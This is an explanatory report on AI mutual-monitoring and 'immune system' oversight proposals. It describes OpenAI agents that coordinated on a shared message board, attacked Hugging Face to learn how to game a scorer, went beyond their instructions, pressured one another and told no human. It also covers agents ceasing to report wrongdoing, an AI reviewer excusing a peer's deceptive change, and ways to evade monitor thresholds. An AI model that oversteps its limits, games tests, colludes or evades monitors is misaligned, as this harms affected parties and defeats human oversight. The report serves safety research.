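Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because nothing in their training rewarded it. A review that finds a colleague's mistake raises the whole company's reward, while a message to a regulator takes time and earns no reward. This would explain why the agents checked one another more and told outsiders less. But the researchers did not test the explanation, and the whistleblowing results do not fully fit it. Reporting in that test recovered from its low point to 68% at step 190 before falling to 53%, although the rewards had not changed. Over the whole of training, the change in reporting was not statistically significant.

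The researchers also did not train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computing, so the effect might have come from ordinary training rather than teamwork. They cite a 2025 study by Agrawal and colleagues in which single agents also reported less wrongdoing when their tasks were more complex or they had other options.

The results are also hard to generalise because the model, with 120 billion parameters, is well below the most capable systems, and its training used far less computing than a leading laboratory would use. The first test came at step 50, so the 77% is not the rate before training began. In the cyberattack test, a different model played the accomplices from step 186 onward, but this cannot explain the main result because reporting had almost disappeared by step 150.

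A group of agents that will not join an attack is much safer than one that will, even if none of them reports it. But in the wholesale market, a buyer's agent that refused to help a thief but didn't report it would leave the thief free to ask another agent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents did join an attack. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on a set of tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study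 the risks of advanced AI.

Many of the agents wanted to cheat on the impossible tasks and believed an automated scorer would check how they had found their answers. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

Some agents objected. One decided the activity was malicious and took no part. Another refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but carried on with the rest of the attack. Many recognised they were exceeding their instructions and continued anyway. One of them reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

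None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) gives only the upper figure, six. Some of these agents thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead. One agent that found a private key in the logs posted a call for urgent containment on the board, so its warning went to the group that had probably caused the problem.

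This result is evidence against the idea that a large enough group of agents will contain at least one whistleblower. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been about one in 170,000. Either the true chance was far below 1% or the agents' decisions were not independent. Both are plausible, because most of the activity came from one model and the agents could see that their peers were continuing.

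### Loyalty and peer pressure

The agents sometimes restrained one another. One gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent obeyed. The second agent objected even though it had already crossed several other lines itself and made some of the discoveries that led to the attack. The procedure worked less well when another agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

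The agents more often used peer pressure to advance the group's project. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers who had little time left and pressed them if they hesitated. One recruiter told a reluctant volunteer that its result could save hundreds of others and added "please honor commit". The volunteer appears to have agreed, partly out of fairness.

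In less than a week, the agents developed rules about who owned a piece of work and who could pause or veto it. Some also began signing their messages so that others could not impersonate them. Emergent Machine Ethics predicts that AI systems will develop norms through interaction, and these agents did so without instructions. But the norms helped the group cheat, much as the imaginary sellers' boycott protected their cartel. A monitor that learned its standards from this group might have treated the agent that refused to take part as deviant.

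The investigation hints that AI monitors may excuse other AI systems. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident. According to a footnote quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private repository under an innocent description, and the AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer flagged the first's assessment as possibly too harsh, because the agent had the message board's approval. The investigators saw no sign that either reviewer was lying. This is one anecdote, but it resembles Goel and colleagues' finding that models grade similar models' answers too generously.

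### How far does the case generalise?

The incident did not test a mutual-monitoring system, because OpenAI had not asked the agents to watch one another and they had no obvious channel for reports. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running under reduced safeguards, and an internal research model drove most of the activity. Agents with normal safeguards and a clear reporting channel might have behaved better. In the Avalon-M1 tests, however, agents could report to people, and they still mostly stopped doing so in two of the three tests.

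The investigation was also narrow. OpenAI set the dates, agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts came only from those that had used the message board, so the count might omit agents that found the board and left without taking part. Readers on LessWrong criticised these limits, and one objected to using a model to judge an incident in which it had taken part.

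None of the 1,200 potential witnesses alerted OpenAI to the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A conventional internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI found the evidence the next day.

But a company can also fail to act on a tool's warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. More reports from agents would not have helped if OpenAI had responded to them in the same way. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* promises closer monitoring of agents' written reasoning, better alerts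 and a more centralised response to incidents. It also claims that the guardrails in OpenAI's public products would have detected the behaviour. All these measures make OpenAI's own systems and staff responsible for noticing trouble.

### Rewards and leniency

If agents stay silent because they gain nothing by reporting, the obvious remedy is to reward reporting. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes borrowing the leniency programmes that competition authorities use against cartels. The first member to confess and provide evidence escapes punishment, while the others are fined. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

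The same rule could apply to two selling agents that fix prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each gains 10 from the scheme, that the market has a 20% chance of discovering it without help, and that the fine is 30. If both stay silent, each can expect

10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4

A seller that confesses first gives up its gain and pays no fine, so it ends with 0. A seller whose partner confesses first ends with 10 − 30 = −20. If x is the probability that the partner will confess, staying silent is worth

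4(1 − x) − 20x = 4 − 24x

which is negative when x is greater than 1/6. Each seller therefore needs only a modest suspicion of the other to make confessing first the better choice. If the sellers trust each other completely, immunity is not enough, and the market would have to add a reward of more than 4.

Leniency works by dividing the conspirators' interests, which may be difficult with AI agents. The copies in the Avalon-M1 company all receive the same reward, so immunity for one of them would mean little if the company's reward still fell. Some of OpenAI's agents risked their own tasks to help the group, and such agents may also turn down a private reward. Leniency looks more promising for agents with different owners, whose profits and losses are separate.

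Another problem with punishing agents for staying silent, Idowu and colleagues point out, is that a developer can make a small change to a penalised agent and release it as a new one with a clean record. Penalties would have little effect without a reliable register of identities, like the one ALIGN proposes.

An agent that reports another may also need protection. A supplier whose agent reported its largest customer could lose that customer's business, even if the report was correct. The European Union requires safe reporting channels and protection from retaliation for human whistleblowers, and a market could protect agents by hiding the names of those that file reports. But anonymity would make it easier to lie about a competitor, so the market's staff would still have to know who filed each report.

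The number of agents that must support an accusation also affects the incentive to report. In another Avalon-M1 experiment, a stag hunt, eight agents each chose between a small guaranteed payoff and a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share that cooperated fell from 98% to 56% during training, and the agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff. A market that acted only when several agents made the same accusation would protect honest sellers from a single false one, but a cautious agent with a true accusation might wait for others to go first.

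Sanctions can change behaviour in these games. In a test where agents could contribute to a common fund, their average contribution peaked at 81% of what they had, fell to 31% and ended at about half. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. But these agents were enforcing a norm that benefited their own group. The experiment does not show that punishment would lead agents to make more reports to a regulator, which protect outsiders. In a fishing game in the same study, agents could report one another to an authority. They never did, but they also kept close to the sustainable catch, so they had little to report.

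### Monitors whose job is to report

A market could use separate agents whose only job is to inform on traders, instead of rewarding every trader for informing on the others. Idowu and colleagues call these whistleblower agents and propose rewarding them explicitly for exposing collusion. Zarov and colleagues also suggest training such agents, and plan to experiment with rewards for reporting to outsiders. Neither group has results yet.

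Training the monitors separately would remove the conflict between reporting and finishing a task, but they would still have a reason not to report if they shared in the traders' success. A monitor that received a percentage of the market's sales, for example, would lose income whenever it exposed a large seller, so its reward has to come from something other than sales.

Some readers of the Hugging Face investigation suggested a simpler incentive, naming and honouring the agent that had refused to take part. Future models will probably learn from accounts of the incident, and they might imitate an agent that people praised. Another reader thought the effect would be far too small to matter. One reader proposed testing this by training copies of a model on the report with and without the praise and comparing their behaviour.

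### The danger of over-reporting

A reward for reporting can easily produce too many reports. Suppose an agent gains r when the market's staff confirm a report and loses c when they reject it. If p is the probability that the accusation is true, the agent profits on average when

pr > (1 − p)c

which means that p must be greater than c/(r + c). If false reports cost nothing, the agent should report everybody. With a reward of 9 and a penalty of 1, it should report any seller it thinks has more than a 10% chance of being guilty. If the penalty is 9 and the reward is 1, it should keep quiet unless it is more than 90% sure.

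The low threshold may be right for thefts that could bankrupt a trader, but staff have to read the reports. If each of 4,000 agents filed one mistaken report a week, the staff would receive about 570 a day. They could easily overlook the one that mattered, and an attacker could make that more likely by having captured agents file hundreds of plausible complaints. AI systems could sort the reports, but a sympathetic or captured sorter could hide the important one.

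A whistleblower agent that received a bonus for every confirmed fraud could also earn more by encouraging a weak agent to commit fraud and then reporting it. Idowu and colleagues warn that aggressive sanctions may make agents too cautious to work together, even when cooperation benefits everyone. Two sellers might avoid discussing a shared delivery lorry, for example, because they feared an accusation. This lost cooperation would add to the security tax that Peigné and colleagues measured.

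The market could limit these problems by paying monitors for accuracy on staged cases instead of for each report. A monitor that could not tell staged cases from real ones would then lose money by accusing every agent.

### When every agent is also a monitor

Proponents of mutual monitoring have good reason to want insiders to report, because a participant could describe a plot that may be spread over many conversations, none of which looks harmful by itself. One commenter on the Hugging Face investigation feared that staff would soon be unable to recognise such coordination from any single agent's record, even if the alerts worked.

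But a market cannot treat the absence of such reports as a sign of safety unless it knows how often guilty groups are reported. Suppose that one group of agents in ten is planning a fraud and that honest groups never file reports. If 77% of the guilty groups contain an agent that reports the plan, a silent group has only a 2.5% chance of being guilty. If none of them do, the chance is still 10%. In the Avalon-M1 cyberattack test, the reporting rate fell from 77% to 20% in 50 steps of training. A market would therefore need to repeat its tests whenever its agents' models changed.

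The designs differ in how much they depend on agents' willingness to report one another. ALIGN's edge sensors read the logs directly, so a loyal or indifferent trader could not hide its colleagues' behaviour just by staying silent. The part of the plan that relies on agents' reports is much more vulnerable to such silence. The health checks that Shen and colleagues propose run automatically, but an agent's defences could still fail to warn others if the agent had been trained to put its own group first.

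It also matters who receives the reports. When OpenAI's agents took a concern to the message board, they were asking the group to judge itself. Kurishita's federation could have the same weakness, and so could ALIGN's network once people had handed over most decisions. Under either plan, an agent would need a way to report the monitors directly to a person, without the monitors' approval.

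## Where does the comparison with biology hold, and how have researchers received it?

A cell infected by a virus automatically displays fragments of the virus's proteins on its surface, and T cells that recognise the fragments can destroy it. An AI agent, by contrast, can notice wrongdoing and not report it. The comparison with biology fails in several other ways too, but it still offers useful principles for designing a network of monitors.

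### What the comparison contributes

Reis and La Cava, who work on health informatics at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School, make the most careful use of the comparison. To find misalignment in AI models, some researchers look only at a model's answers to various inputs, while others look only at the activity inside its neural network. Reis and La Cava think either method alone can miss misalignment, especially when a model behaves well because it recognises a test. They propose combining the two, using design principles from immunology and cybersecurity.

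One principle is diversity. The body has many types of immune cell, and a microbe that evades one may not evade the next. In the wholesale market, this would mean using monitors that rely on different evidence rather than adding copies of one monitor. One could read messages, another follow payments, and a third examine a selling agent's internal activity if the agent's owner allowed it.

The body's defences are also distributed, so they can meet an infection wherever it enters. Reis and La Cava want to check several layers of one neural network, which is a much smaller project than ALIGN's plan for monitors all over the world. Success inside a single model would be little evidence that a worldwide system would work.

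ALIGN appeals to biology mainly because an immune system can learn to fight pathogens that the body has never met. B cells do this by mutating their antibody genes, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to the pathogen multiply. The market could similarly respond to a new kind of fraud by generating hundreds of variations on a detector and keeping the best ones. But a B cell's success depends on how tightly its antibody binds, which is a physical fact, while the market would need people or other AI systems to decide which past deals were frauds.

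Reis and La Cava's version of tolerance is to turn down oversensitive detectors, partly so that the people who maintain a system don't start ignoring constant alerts. Repair matters because they assume that every method will eventually fail. They want plans for falling back safely and correcting the damage. Even after a thief in the market was isolated, staff would still have to return the stolen money, reconnect any honest sellers that the monitors had cut off by mistake, and find out how the thief had avoided detection.

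Their most useful principle is probably "strategic diversity", which means checking a model with different methods from those used to align it. They compare using the same methods to a cleaner who turns on the ceiling light and catches the insects in the open, followed by an inspector who uses the same light and finds none because the rest are under the sofa. In the market, if a developer trains a selling agent until a text classifier stops flagging its messages, monitors that use the same classifier will find nothing wrong, even if the agent has only learned to word its frauds differently. Payment records would be a better check.

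Cybersecurity experts already recommend independent audits for much the same reason, so this principle does not depend on immunology. The early evidence that Reis and La Cava cite also comes from ordinary alignment research. In one experiment, four teams examined a model trained to have a hidden objective, and one team found the objective by combining behavioural tests with inspecting the model's internal features. In another, monitoring both behaviour and reasoning during training substantially reduced deception. These results support combining different methods, but neither experiment tested whether agents can police one another.

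Reis and La Cava also admit that running several methods takes more computing power, produces more false alarms and requires someone to reconcile the results. For example, if the message monitor flags a seller as a thief with high confidence and the payment monitor detects nothing unusual, the market still has to decide what to do.

### Monitoring as one layer of safety

Baldi and Segerie, of the University of California, Irvine, and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, draw their comparison from human society instead of the immune system. They ask how humans have survived the dangers of their own intelligence, and find several layers of protection. People have some inborn empathy, learn from their parents, and are taught explicit principles. They also live under laws and watch one another, and the police intervene if all this fails.

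Each layer has a counterpart in AI. Developers might build something like empathy into a model's architecture, train it on human examples and feedback, and give it written principles. Governments could write detailed laws for AI systems. The systems could monitor one another on a large scale while people monitored them, and an "AI autonomous police" could catch any that misbehaved. Baldi and Segerie see an early form of this monitoring in factories where AI monitors robots under human supervision.

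Mutual monitoring is therefore only one layer of their scheme and probably depends on the others. Neighbours can keep a street fairly safe because most people don't want to burgle houses. If most of the market's agents would steal whenever they could, a few hundred monitors would have a much harder job.

The comparison with police also draws attention to the right of appeal, which a cell targeted by a T cell does not have. People can challenge an arrest in court, and an honest seller that the monitors have isolated also needs some way to appeal. Designers who think only about immune systems may forget to provide one. Baldi and Segerie even suggest looking for an AI equivalent of rehabilitation centres.

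The researchers who drew this parallel are cautious about how far it goes. They note that neither evolution nor culture has made human intelligence safe, as wars and genocides show. They also point out that AI systems, unlike brains, can quickly make exact copies of themselves. This is partly an advantage for an AI immune system, because one monitor could send a new detector to thousands of others in seconds, whereas a person who recovers from measles cannot pass their immune cells to a neighbour. But misbehaving AI systems could share a successful trick just as quickly.

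### Whose immune system?

A body's immune system protects a single organism, whereas the members of a market have conflicting interests. If a buying agent tells its customers that a drill is cheaper on a rival site, the customers save money, but the seller loses a sale and the market's owner loses a commission. Whether the monitors should treat this agent as deviant depends on whose interests they are meant to protect.

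*The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025) proposes that the most advanced AI systems serve as an "immune system" for a safe society of diverse intelligences. When ALIGN's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter announced its launch on 1 January 2026, it repeated the hope expressed in the manifesto that humans and AIs would protect one another's well-being. In this comparison, society as a whole is the host. But the buyers, the seller and the market's owner all belong to society, so treating society as the host doesn't settle their dispute about the drill. Emergent Machine Ethics might eventually supply rules for such cases, though those rules would not necessarily favour people.

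A more practical answer is to choose a smaller host. A hospital that owns all the agents on its network can decide what they are for and what counts as harm, so the comparison with biology works fairly well there. It also works fairly well for Shen and colleagues' design, which protects one agent with one owner. The comparison weakens as a network takes in more owners and countries.

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, point out that agents may work across cultures and legal systems with different ideas of fairness, so somebody needs the authority to define it. They also warn that others may misuse surveillance meant to protect people. A body doesn't have this problem, because nobody else owns its immune system, but the market's owner could, for example, search the monitors' logs for sellers planning to move to a competitor.

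### Recognising the defenders

Immune cells move through a body that recognises and feeds them, but defensive agents on the open internet would have no such advantage. This difference came up in March 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, in a discussion that followed the post *Personality Self-Replicators*. The post, by the pseudonymous eggsyntax, is about agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks.

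A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. An agent could upload these files to a rented server in about a second and start a copy of itself there. It would not need to upload a large model's weights, which could fill a terabyte, because the copy could pay to use a commercial model. eggsyntax fears that such agents could spread outside human control, much as computer viruses do, and support themselves through scams, but does not treat them as a likely threat to humanity's survival.

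One commenter thought an "immune system" should be easy to add, since anyone can start a self-replicating agent. eggsyntax doubted it, because the companies that rent out servers and sell model access would be trying to shut down self-copying agents and might well shut down the defenders too.

eggsyntax suggested giving the defenders credentials. A password would probably leak, so a recognised organisation would instead use its private cryptographic key to sign each defender's identity number and a time stamp. A hosting company could check the signature and leave the defender alone until the credential expired, at which point the defender should shut itself down. Companies might also trust an agent that could prove it was running on a security agency's servers.

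The best lifetime for a credential depends on how often thieves steal one. A thief who steals a 24-hour credential at a random moment can use it for 12 hours on average. Cutting the lifetime to one hour reduces this to 30 minutes, but 300 monitors would then need 7,200 new credentials a day instead of 300. A short lifetime would not stop a hijacked monitor, because its own credential would still be valid.

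Credentials would solve much of the recognition problem, but they need an issuer that everyone trusts. The body has no such issuer, and avoiding a single point of control is one of the main attractions of the immune comparison. Whoever held the signing key could decide which monitors were legitimate, and anyone who stole it could create false ones. This matters less inside the wholesale market because the owner already controls who may trade. On the open internet, several rival organisations would have to agree on an issuer.

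Another commenter thought the comparison held up well in one respect. Defenders usually cannot read a suspicious agent's files, so they have to judge it from outside, much as immune cells recognize other cells by their surface markers. Warning signs might include renting new servers, opening accounts automatically and using throwaway email addresses. But ordinary software does some of these things too, and the commenter thought only hosting companies and model providers had enough data to look for the patterns. A worldwide immune system would therefore depend heavily on a few companies.

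### Defenders that copy themselves

When an infection starts, the body makes many copies of the immune cells that can fight it. Defensive agents could copy themselves too, but eggsyntax thinks they would probably lose to agents that devote no resources to being useful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each scamming agent earns enough each day to pay for one copy of itself, so the number of scammers doubles daily. Each defender earns the same but spends a fifth of it on monitoring, so the number of defenders grows by a factor of 1.8 each day. If both sides start with one agent, there are 1,024 scammers and about 357 defenders after ten days, and scammers outnumber defenders by about 24 to one after 30 days.

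A commenter replied that people could give the defenders money and computing power and try to deny both to the scammers. This is much closer to how a body works, since immune cells don't have to find their own food. In the example, subsidizing the full cost of monitoring would let the defenders keep pace, and closing the scammers' accounts would put the defenders ahead.

Copies can also change, because an agent "mutates" whenever it edits the files that define it. A defender might gradually lose its restraint or start protecting itself instead of its customers. eggsyntax notes that biology has the same problem, because leukaemia and lymphoma are cancers of immune cells. The market could avoid this by starting 300 monitors itself, paying their costs and forbidding them to make copies, which fits eggsyntax's first impression that letting defenders reproduce is a bad idea. Its defences could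 then no longer expand automatically during an outbreak, but staff could keep some monitors in reserve.

The biology of infection offers a more useful warning about the attackers. One commenter argued that a crackdown that removes most harmful agents but not all of them could leave the most resistant ones to multiply, as an unfinished course of antibiotics might. The commenter advised against using a measure unless it would probably eliminate them all. eggsyntax agreed, provided that the agents were really evolving. This advice seems too strict for the market, where waiting for a perfect measure could mean many more thefts. But the risk of resistance is a good reason to use several measures at once, for example by closing a gang's accounts and servers and cutting off its access to models on the same day.

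Even a large operation may not eliminate malware permanently. In 2021, agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop Emotet, a widespread malware family. According to eggsyntax, it was spreading again within a year.

### Opponents that can plan

Pathogens evolve many ways to evade the immune system through random mutation and selection, but they cannot study how it works. A capable AI agent might read a published description of the market's monitors and plan how to evade them. If it learned that they flag any seller that asks for account details more than 20 times an hour, it could open ten seller accounts and ask 15 times an hour from each.

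A commenter on eggsyntax's post made a similar point about self-replicating agents. These agents could predict a threat and adapt before it arrived, make large changes to themselves instead of small random ones, and borrow useful features from other agents. Harmful agents that looked helpful would also be more likely to survive. In eggsyntax's view, each agent tries to solve the problems in front of it, while selection favours the agents that spread best.

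Probably the most important difference between the two kinds of immunity is that pathogens evolve blindly, while an AI system could understand the defences against it and plan around them. Immune systems have survived millions of years of infection, which is evidence that they can cope with blind evolution, but not that they could cope with an opponent that understands them. Experience from cybersecurity, where attackers do plan, is more relevant.

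In response, defenders can keep their exact thresholds secret and vary them between monitors. They can also use AI to search for weaknesses before the attackers do, which gives them some of the same foresight. A third option is to examine the agent's internal activity. Reis and La Cava quote the view that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception, so a detector might find traces of a plan there. They also caution that related techniques can be unreliable in situations unlike those researchers developed them on.

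A simpler option is to use controls that work even when the attacker understands them. Jenkins and colleagues suggest putting fixed rules around certain actions while leaving the rest of an agent's behaviour flexible. If every transfer above $10,000 needed human approval, a thief who knew the rule still couldn't make a large transfer without that approval. The thief could try many small transfers, so the market would also need a limit on the daily total.

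### The cost of learning

Immunity improved over a very long time because animals with weaker defences were more likely to die before passing on their genes. Engineers cannot let customers die to find out which defences work, and if a worldwide AI immune system failed, there would be no other world to replace ours.

Engineers can make up for some of this with tests. They could simulate 10,000 frauds in a night, change the monitors and repeat the test the next day. Baldi and Segerie add that evolution's partial success in making people moral gives some hope of at least similar success with AI. But a simulation covers only the attacks someone has thought to include, and the agents keep changing. Baldi and Segerie estimate that it takes about two decades to raise a well-adjusted human and about a year to produce an aligned frontier model. Monitors might therefore have only about a year to learn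 about each new kind of agent.

The market could also test different monitors in, say, ten separate sections, limit how much money each section handles and keep whatever works best. This would recreate some of evolution's variety without risking the whole market at once. Small trials would not reveal problems that appear only when millions of agents interact, and failures would still harm some customers.

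A few commenters on eggsyntax's post thought early failures might help. One suggested that going without good defences at first might be better, because an outbreak of rogue agents would alarm the public. Another answered that a warning loses its value if people can say somebody deliberately left the defences off. The second view is more convincing, since real defences will probably fail often enough to provide warnings.

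### Reception

Few researchers outside the proponents' circle have engaged with the idea of an AI immune system for society. The proponents have held public events, such as a July 2025 discussion in Tokyo that *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes. ALIGN has found partners for its competition, though the prizes were small. No major AI developer appears to have adopted the plan, and no independent group appears to have tested its regional or global layers.

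Researchers have shown more interest in parts of the idea. Computer scientists have tested immune-inspired detectors for decades, and Darabi and colleagues combined one with trust scores for AI agents. Reis and La Cava acknowledge support from the US National Library of Medicine. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes a proposal for a varied ecosystem of AI systems that balance and correct one another. The proposal rests on a mathematical claim that perfect alignment is impossible, not on immunology, so people can support it without accepting the biological comparison.

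The response on LessWrong has been uneven. The site's moderators recommended *Personality Self-Replicators*, but its author and most of the commenters were more interested in the threat than in an immune system to stop it. In another discussion, a user named Lee recommended biology as a model for AI safety and mentioned artificial immune systems, but said that an earlier post on the subject "went under the radar". That is only weak evidence of a lack of interest in the idea, since many posts attract few readers.

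In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that measures whether AI systems can obtain money and computing power and copy themselves. According to eggsyntax, it contains the earliest description of agents that spread without copying their model's weights. Such tests could help the designers of an AI immune system understand the threat, but they do not measure how well any defence works.

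The most direct expert judgment of similar tools comes from a July 2026 review by Jenkins and colleagues. It grew out of a three-day workshop in Valencia that March, where 30 experts from universities, companies and governments discussed the security and privacy of AI agents. They considered monitors that would work like antivirus software for groups of agents, "smart firewalls" that control what agents send and receive, and systems that divide oversight among several organisations. The review concludes that none of these is mature enough for confident real-world use.

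The review does not discuss the immune-system proposals by name, but its conclusion applies to them because they rely on the same kinds of tool. It reports expert opinion rather than new tests. The experts also saw that every level of supervision raises the question of who supervises it, and that each level needs more computing power. But they did not reject AI monitors. They thought that large groups of agents might become too complicated for human analysts to follow, so oversight might need help from AI. They left open whether people, simpler software or certified AI agents should do the auditing.

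Press and industry interest grew after the incidents of summer 2026. Bomey and Sabin (2026) reported in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* that executives, researchers and security professionals wanted to use AI to investigate and stop rogue agents. Hugging Face had already used a Chinese AI model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, after the safeguards on American models hindered the work. In September, the chipmaker Nvidia announced an open-source platform, involving more than 100 other companies, that can monitor agents and potentially quarantine them.

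Nvidia's platform is much closer to practical use than the ALIGN proposal, and quarantine is a form of containment. But Bomey and Sabin do not describe it as a system in which agents watch one another, and they report no results from it. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells chips, and an analyst they quote notes that running security agents beside ordinary ones requires extra computing. Some security teams that would have to install these tools are already overwhelmed by new threats and the number of products on offer.

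## How do these proposals compare with other forms of collective oversight?

An AI immune system is one form of collective oversight, in which several parties, human or AI, share the work of checking AI behaviour. Most other forms depend less on agents' willingness to watch one another. They change the rules of the market, set two AI systems against each other, or let outsiders inspect and stop agents. One of them, a public list of penalties that a program enforces, has greatly reduced collusion in simulated markets.

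### Governed markets

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from the possibility that artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear in a group of agents instead of a single model. They call such a group a "patchwork AGI". For example, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, producing a report none of them could have written alone. Testing each agent separately would not show what the group could do.

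One proposal would keep agents inside markets with controlled borders. An agent would reach outside data only through approved connections, and a person would check its payments, messages and code before they affected the outside world. The researchers admit that every useful connection is also a possible route for harm, and that a capable group of agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking them.

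To enter the market, an agent would need a certificate that it resists attacks, a reliable off switch and an identity tied to its legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, it would also pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. If a payment agent could steal $50,000 with a 40% chance of being caught and having to return the money, theft would be unprofitable only if the deposit were more than $75,000 (0.6 × 50,000 ÷ 0.4). A deposit that large would deter many thieves, but it would also keep out small traders.

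The market would have circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If transactions suddenly sped up, the system might raise fees or limit the fastest agents, and in an emergency it could pause all non-essential activity. A circuit breaker can act before anyone knows which agent caused the trouble, whereas ALIGN's guardians have to decide which agents to isolate. Tomašev and colleagues want the thresholds that trigger the breakers to be secret and changeable.

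Monitors would also map which agents work together and look for "intelligence cores", which are stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information and solve problems no member could solve alone. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a formal way to think about such clusters. It treats a group as a single agent if one can predict what its members do together by assuming that the group rationally pursues a goal. A monitor that looks only for deviant agents could miss a dangerous cluster, because each member might be behaving normally.

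Several independent organisations of trained human overseers would have the authority to investigate and intervene, giving people a larger and more permanent role than in the last phase of the ALIGN proposal. But the market would still need some central infrastructure, such as the register of identities, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the agents could capture it.

The design depends on its layers mostly failing for different reasons. That is more plausible than it would be for ten similar monitors, because a deposit and a speed limit do not share a language model's blind spots. But the AI overseers that decide who loses a deposit could still share those blind spots. The paper reports no tests, and the researchers say many of the measures are not yet fully developed.

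### Institutional AI

Institutional AI borrows from government. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some agents should make rules, others interpret them and others carry out tasks. Agents would also rate one another's compliance, and those with poor ratings would have less influence. If the group's behaviour drifted, its members could propose changes to the rules.

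This is close to mutual monitoring, and the researchers recognise the same danger, that AI supervisors may fail together or collude. They propose giving supervisors different sources of information and separate powers. In the wholesale market, a monitor that accused a seller could not also decide the case or rewrite the rule.

Separating powers would prevent a captured monitor from cutting off a competitor by itself. It would help less against honest mistakes if the accuser and the judge ran on the same model.

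The version the group later tested relies much less on agents judging one another. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules in a "governance graph", a public document that lists the positions an agent can be in, what moves it between them, and what penalties apply. A seller might go from good standing to a warning, a fine and then suspension, and could regain good standing by behaving well. A program called the Oracle looks for evidence of collusion in public market results. Another, the Controller, applies only the penalties in the document and keeps a permanent log. Neither rewrites the agents' decisions, so any change in behaviour comes from the incentives and what the agents know about the rules.

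The researchers tried this in simulated markets where two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of several products to sell. Firms in this position can gain by dividing the market. Suppose drills and saws cost nothing to make, and the price of each in dollars is 12 minus the number of that product on sale. If two sellers compete in both products, each does best by offering four drills and four saws, which sell for $4 each and earn each seller $32. If one seller takes all the drills and the other all the saws, each sells six items at $6 and earns $36, while customers pay 50% more per item.

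Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs with no rules against collusion, and in 5.6% (five runs) with the governance graph. The average score on the researchers' collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. A written ban without enforcement, tested in a third set of runs, produced no reliable improvement.

The result is good evidence that enforcement matters and that telling agents to compete is not enough. The experiment covered six combinations of models, including pairs from different companies. But each market had only two firms, and the public results contained the evidence the Oracle needed. The experiment also used an outside referee, so it provides little evidence about whether agents could referee one another, which both the original idea of Institutional AI and the immune-system proposals require.

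### Lessons from human cartels

Competition authorities have fought secret cooperation for much longer than AI researchers have. Idowu and colleagues sort the authorities' methods into sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance, and suggest an AI version of each.

Fines work on companies because they reduce profits, and a learning algorithm can receive a similar penalty during training. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, pricing algorithms learned to collude when nobody intervened. When the researchers penalised any price above the market average, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. An agent built on a language model might instead lose its memory, its tools or its right to trade. Each of these sanctions requires someone to detect the collusion first, and a simple rule against high prices could punish an honest seller who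 charges more for a better product.

Audits can supply some of the evidence. Idowu and colleagues recommend making some audits random, so that agents cannot behave well only when they expect an inspection. Auditors could also replay a negotiation with some messages changed or removed. If two sellers still arrived at the same price, they probably did not coordinate through those messages.

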